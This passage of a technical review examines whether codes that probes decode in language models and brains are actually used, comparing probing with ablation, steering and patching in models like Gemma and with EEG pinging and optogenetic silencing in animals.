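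Their own probe, also linear, passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best. They trained it on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with an instruction, which breaks the usual link between truthfulness and compliance. Gemma appears able to keep a stable code for what it would normally treat as true while it plays a character who disagrees, and many probes seem to miss this code because they learned something correlated with it. However, a short character prompt is a milder test than a long conversation. Applying the new probe at the end of the chakra conversation would show whether the code persists there too.

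## Interventions that test whether a transferable code is used

Suppose a truth probe kept separating true from false answers throughout the chakra conversation. The code would be stable, but Gemma might still not use it to produce its answers. A generalization matrix can't show whether the code is used, because it depends only on the recorded activity and the labels.

Two small circuits can give the same decoding results even if only one of them uses the decoded neuron to control behavior. In both, neurons 1 and 2 fire 10 spikes per second more for content A than for content B throughout a delay, with independent noise whose standard deviation is 10 spikes per second. The neurons that control the response receive input only from neuron 1 in the first circuit and only from neuron 2 in the second. A decoder of neuron 1 has an AUC of 0.76 in every cell of the temporal generalization matrix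 for both circuits, but silencing neuron 1 destroys the behavior in the first circuit and has no effect on it in the second.

### Changing activity along one direction

Let *x* be the activity and *u* the decoder's direction, scaled to length 1. Researchers mainly use three interventions:

- Removal (ablation) subtracts the part of the activity that lies along *u*, leaving *x* − (*u* · *x*)*u*.
- Addition (steering) pushes the activity along *u*, giving *x* + α*u*.
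- Replacement (patching) swaps the part along *u*, or the whole vector, for the one recorded with a different input.

If the changes are small, the system's output responds to them roughly as *r* · *x*, where *r* is the direction to which the output is most sensitive. With δ as the class difference, the direction *u* then contributes

(*r* · *u*) × (*u* · δ)

to the difference in output between A and B. Successful decoding shows that the second factor is not zero. Steering tests the first factor, so it can change behavior even if the content never varies along *u*. Removal tests the product.

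Removal can miss a code that the system uses. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) points out that a model may have "backup" circuits that use other subspaces at the same time. Steering can make an unused code look used, because a large push can disrupt behavior simply by creating activity that never occurs naturally. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of steering in random directions.

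An intervention tests whether a code transfers only if it takes a direction from one time, layer or position and applies it at another.

### Four combinations of transfer and use

| | Changing the activity alters behavior | Changing the activity has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | A number direction added at later tokens | Task identity at most tokens of a prompt |
| Does not transfer | Task vectors that work only at matching tokens | Random directions used as controls |

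*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) comes close to the full test. The researchers trained a probe at the last input token to predict the number a model would output, then added the probe's direction at every newly generated token. With the best layers, 14 to 19, the model gave a larger number than before in 73 percent of cases, far more often than under a null intervention. But any larger number counted as a success, so the model may not have been using the exact value.

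A code can also transfer to layers where changing it has little effect on behavior. Gilg and colleagues' preference probes transferred well among Gemma's later layers, but adding the preference vector to the task's tokens changed the model's choices mainly when done at earlier layers, perhaps because in later layers attention had already carried the information to later tokens.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a sharper separation across token positions. They gave Gemma 3 models several worked examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite, followed by a new question. Linear decoders could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens that recur in each example. Decoders trained on the other formatting tokens also identified the task at the colon just before the answer, with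 perfect accuracy for most tasks and 75 to 81 percent accuracy for tasks that select or rearrange items in a list.

The researchers then copied the whole activation vector from one of these tokens into the same token of a prompt without examples. Copying it at the colon before the answer often made the model perform the task. Copying the vector at the other tokens restored almost no accuracy for most tasks, although the task was just as easy to decode there. The model may still use those tokens, because each test changed only one token at one layer and could miss a signal spread over several tokens. Vectors from an earlier colon also partly restored the task when copied to the final colon.

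The same study has the closest example of states that guide behavior but do not transfer. Some prompts required different tasks in a row, such as giving a word's opposite and then naming a product's maker, with commas between the answers. At a comma, a vector copied from the matching comma of another prompt made 20 to 46 percent of the next answers correct, depending on the model. A vector from the colon before the first answer made less than half a percent correct. But the content had probably changed along with the code, since the colon's vector mainly carried the first task.

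### A date probe the model did not need

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked language models questions such as how many days are between March 15 and June 22. They trained a linear probe on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to predict the sine and cosine of the day of the year, which place the dates on a circle. The probe explained 98.1 percent of the variance at layer 1.

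At the same layer, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions that the answers depended on. DAS chooses a small subspace by its effect on the model's output instead of by how well it predicts a label. (According to the paper, the search minimized the model's error with the subspace removed. That would find harmless directions, so the researchers presumably maximized the error.)

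| Removed at layer 1 | Accuracy on duration questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% |
| The probe's directions | About 41% |
| The four-dimensional DAS subspace | 0% |

The loss of 0.6 percentage points from removing the probe's directions was no larger than the loss from removing random ones.

Fadnavis and colleagues summarize the difference between the two subspaces with the readout–mediator angle. The "readout" is the probe's subspace and the "mediator" is the one on which the answers depend. To calculate the angle, find the pair of directions, one from each subspace, that are closest to each other, and measure the angle between them. Then do the same among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until none are left, and average the results:

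θ̄ = (1/*k*) ∑ arccos σᵢ

Here *k* is the number of dimensions of each subspace, and σᵢ is the cosine for the *i*th pair. The average is 0 degrees for identical subspaces and 90 degrees for completely perpendicular ones. In Gemma it was 88 degrees, compared with the 88.3 expected for two random subspaces, so the probe's directions were no closer than chance to the ones that mattered.

The angle alone isn't enough to predict the effect of an intervention. The researchers' formula linking the two assumes that activity varies equally in all directions, but at layer 1 the DAS subspace held 26.4 times as much of the activity as a random subspace would. The random controls are therefore weaker too, since removing a random subspace changed the activity much less. But the amount of activity removed probably doesn't explain the whole collapse, because removing the four directions of greatest variance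 caused a drop of at most 18.5 points.

The meaning of the collapse is less clear. Removing the DAS subspace raised the model's loss on the correct answer by 69. Guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5 per token, or 37 for a three-digit answer. The intervention therefore did more than remove information about the dates, because it made the correct answer far less likely than random guessing would. Even so, most of the damage was specific to the task. Accuracy on duration questions fell 12.6 times as much as the average for 240 prompts unrelated to the calendar.

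The result for the probe is more convincing because the researchers also tried LEACE, which erases everything a linear probe could read about a label along any direction, and accuracy again did not fall. At layer 1, the model evidently didn't need the day of the year in linear form, though it could still have used the month and the day of the month separately. High decoding accuracy may have reflected little more than the presence of the date in the input, since a similar probe explained 95.6 percent of the variance in Pythia 1.4B before it was trained.

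Fadnavis and colleagues found the same separation in four models of up to 9 billion parameters. In single-digit addition, removing the probe's directions did not lower performance, while removing the DAS subspace lowered it by 68 points. Their suggestion that this is a general failure of probing goes too far, because *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports successful interventions on circles for days of the week and months that its researchers had found with probes. Those interventions replaced the model's position on the circle instead of removing the circle, and the two studies also used different layers and questions. How researchers fit the probe may also matter, since *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes without regularization favor features that are unfaithful under intervention.

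*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a second case in which a model didn't need information that a probe could decode. In six models, linear decoders could read a count at all four depths tested, but the answers didn't change when the researchers held the activity fixed along the count direction. Removing a different subspace at the last of these depths left at most 6 of 20 answers intact, while removing random subspaces of up to 32 dimensions left all 20 intact.

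Whether a model uses a direction also depends on which later component could read it. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) split a 22-dimensional subspace that affects numerical answers into 9 dimensions that the model's output map for digits can read and 13 that it can't. Those 13 dimensions still preserved relations between numbers. A test of the output map alone would miss them, although later layers might convert them into a form that the output map can read.

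### The same push with opposite effects

Lampinen and colleagues also steered Gemma at different points in a conversation. Their factuality probe read the answer token, which is too late to influence the answer, so for steering they trained a new probe at the token just before it. They trained this probe to predict whether the factual answer was yes, using general questions from both an empty context and an opposite-day context.

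In an empty context, adding the new direction made the model more likely to answer yes, as intended. It had a similar effect on questions about consciousness after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it pushed answers about chakras toward no.

In the formula above, the steering direction *u* stayed the same, so the sign of *r* · *u* must have changed. The conversation had altered how the rest of the model responded to *u*. A probe score at the steered token couldn't show this, because it measures only the activity along *u*.

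The reversal has at least two possible explanations. The direction may have come to mean something else after the conversation, or it may still have represented the true answer while the role led the model to reverse that answer, as it should on opposite day. Steering the model on general science questions after the same conversation would show whether the reversal was specific to the topic.

Lampinen and colleagues caution that the steering and the original probing used different token positions, which play different roles in the model. The steering results therefore don't show whether the model uses the factuality direction that reversed in their main experiment.

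### Memories without ongoing activity

Failed decoding is also ambiguous, because the brain might hold a memory without any neuron signaling it. In *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*, Stokes describes how activity during the cue could temporarily change the strength of synapses, so that the memory affects only how the network responds to its next input. In the prefrontal cortex, such changes could last about two seconds without being refreshed. Holding a memory this way would save energy, because spikes and their effects on other neurons account for much of the brain's energy use.

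Part of the motivation came from experiments in which monkeys had to remember one location while attending to another. The activity that signaled the remembered location disappeared during the attention task and returned afterward, even on trials where the monkeys answered correctly.

Stokes compares the test for a hidden memory to sonar, in which the echo of a known sound reveals an unseen shape. Suppose remembering item A makes neuron 1 respond 20 percent more strongly to input, and remembering item B does the same for neuron 2. Without input, both neurons fire at their resting rates and every decoder is at chance. Now suppose the same pulse of input arrives whichever item is remembered, and that it would normally add 50 spikes per second to each neuron. After A, it adds 60 to neuron 1 and 50 to neuron 2, and after B the reverse. A decoder can now read the memory, even though the pulse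 carried no information about it. This idea fits the monkey recordings of Stokes and colleagues, in which the response to a neutral picture depended on the preceding cue.

Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour*, used the same approach with EEG. Thirty people memorized the angles of two striped patterns, and a cue then indicated which one they would have to recall. During the delay after the cue, a bright, irrelevant picture flashed. The researchers could decode the angle of the cued pattern from the brain's response about 150 to 400 milliseconds after the flash, but not the angle of the pattern that people could forget.

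In a second experiment, 19 people had to recall both patterns, one after the other. While they attended to the first, decoding of the second fell to chance, but after the flash both could be decoded. Decoders trained on activity from when people saw the patterns didn't work on the response to the flash, or vice versa. The flash therefore did not seem to bring back the activity that seeing the patterns had produced.

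People recalled the cued angle better on trials where the flash revealed it more clearly. This links the hidden state to behavior, but only by correlation. A third experiment found no evidence that the flash itself affected accuracy. Because the flash measured the memory without detectably changing it, it could not be used to test whether the brain used the decoded pattern.

The memory may also have been electrically active before the flash, rather than silent. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) reanalyzed the same data in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent* and could decode the unattended pattern from alpha power before the flash. In sessions with generally good decoding, they could also decode it from the voltage. They could not decode patterns that people no longer needed.

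Barbosa and colleagues suggest that the flash may have made an active but weak memory easier to decode by reducing variation between trials. For example, if the class difference stays at 1 while the noise standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.25, d′ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the AUC from 0.64 to 0.71. The flash did reduce variation between trials. In a simulated network with silent synaptic storage, a pulse instead increased it, because it brought back the memory on some trials but not others.

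Magnetic pulses applied through the skull increased the variation in people too, and can affect memory performance. They may therefore reactivate a synaptic trace in a way that a flash does not, although slight shifts in the coil's position could also add variation.

Ongoing activity doesn't rule out a contribution from synapses, and EEG can miss activity that is too weak or scattered. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* therefore uses the more cautious term "activity-quiescent" and notes that it is still unclear how a flash physiologically reveals the memory.

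### Silencing and stimulating neurons

In animals, researchers can interrupt the activity itself. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) recorded from mice waiting to lick in one of two directions. For part of the delay, they used light to silence large parts of the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. The activity specific to the coming movement recovered quickly when they silenced one hemisphere but not when they silenced both, so the intact hemisphere must have supplied the missing information.

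The activity did not recover after both sides were silenced, which is evidence against a synaptic trace within the premotor cortex that can restart the activity by itself. This doesn't rule out a trace that needs a suitable input to reveal it. Because the activity did recover after one side was silenced, a normal response after silencing would be weak evidence that the silenced activity was unnecessary, since the brain may have restored it in time. In the conference abstract *Emergence of robust persistent activity in premotor cortex across learning*, Wang, Abe and colleagues (2025) examine how this robustness develops as mice learn.

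Recovery could also help identify the directions that guide the response. In the circuit model of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, the network corrects only the disturbances that would change the coming movement, which agrees with the selective recovery in the mice. If activity along a decoder direction did not recover but the mouse still responded correctly, that direction would be a poor candidate for the code that guides the response.

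Silencing can also show when an area matters. *A cortico-collicular pathway for motor planning in a memory-dependent perceptual decision task* silenced a motor area on one side of the mouse brain for 500 milliseconds at different points in the trial. Silencing biased the animals' choices by 9.9 percent when applied during the stimulus, 14.4 percent during the delay and 5.8 percent during the response. It had no significant effect between trials. The area was therefore needed during the delay, but because silencing suppresses both the stable and changing parts of its activity, the experiment couldn't show which part the mice used.

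Optogenetic silencing is also not perfectly precise in time. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* found that silencing began within about 10 milliseconds, but neurons fired above their normal rate after the light went off. An intervention aimed at one time slice can therefore disturb neural activity in the next.

Stimulating selected neurons is more precise. In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, Gauld, Packer and colleagues imaged neurons in the part of mouse cortex that processes whisker touch, and used patterned light to activate chosen neurons while the mice compared touches on the left and right. The task involved a perceptual decision with no memory delay, so the study doesn't settle whether memory codes are stable or changing.

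The same technique could test a transferable code more directly. Researchers would train one decoder on activity from early in a memory delay and another on activity from late in the delay, then stimulate neurons late in the delay according to each decoder's weights. If the animal still used the early code, stimulation based on the early decoder's weights should bias its choice more than an equally strong random pattern would. They would also have to record the response to the stimulation, because the activated neurons excite and inhibit others, which could change the intended pattern.
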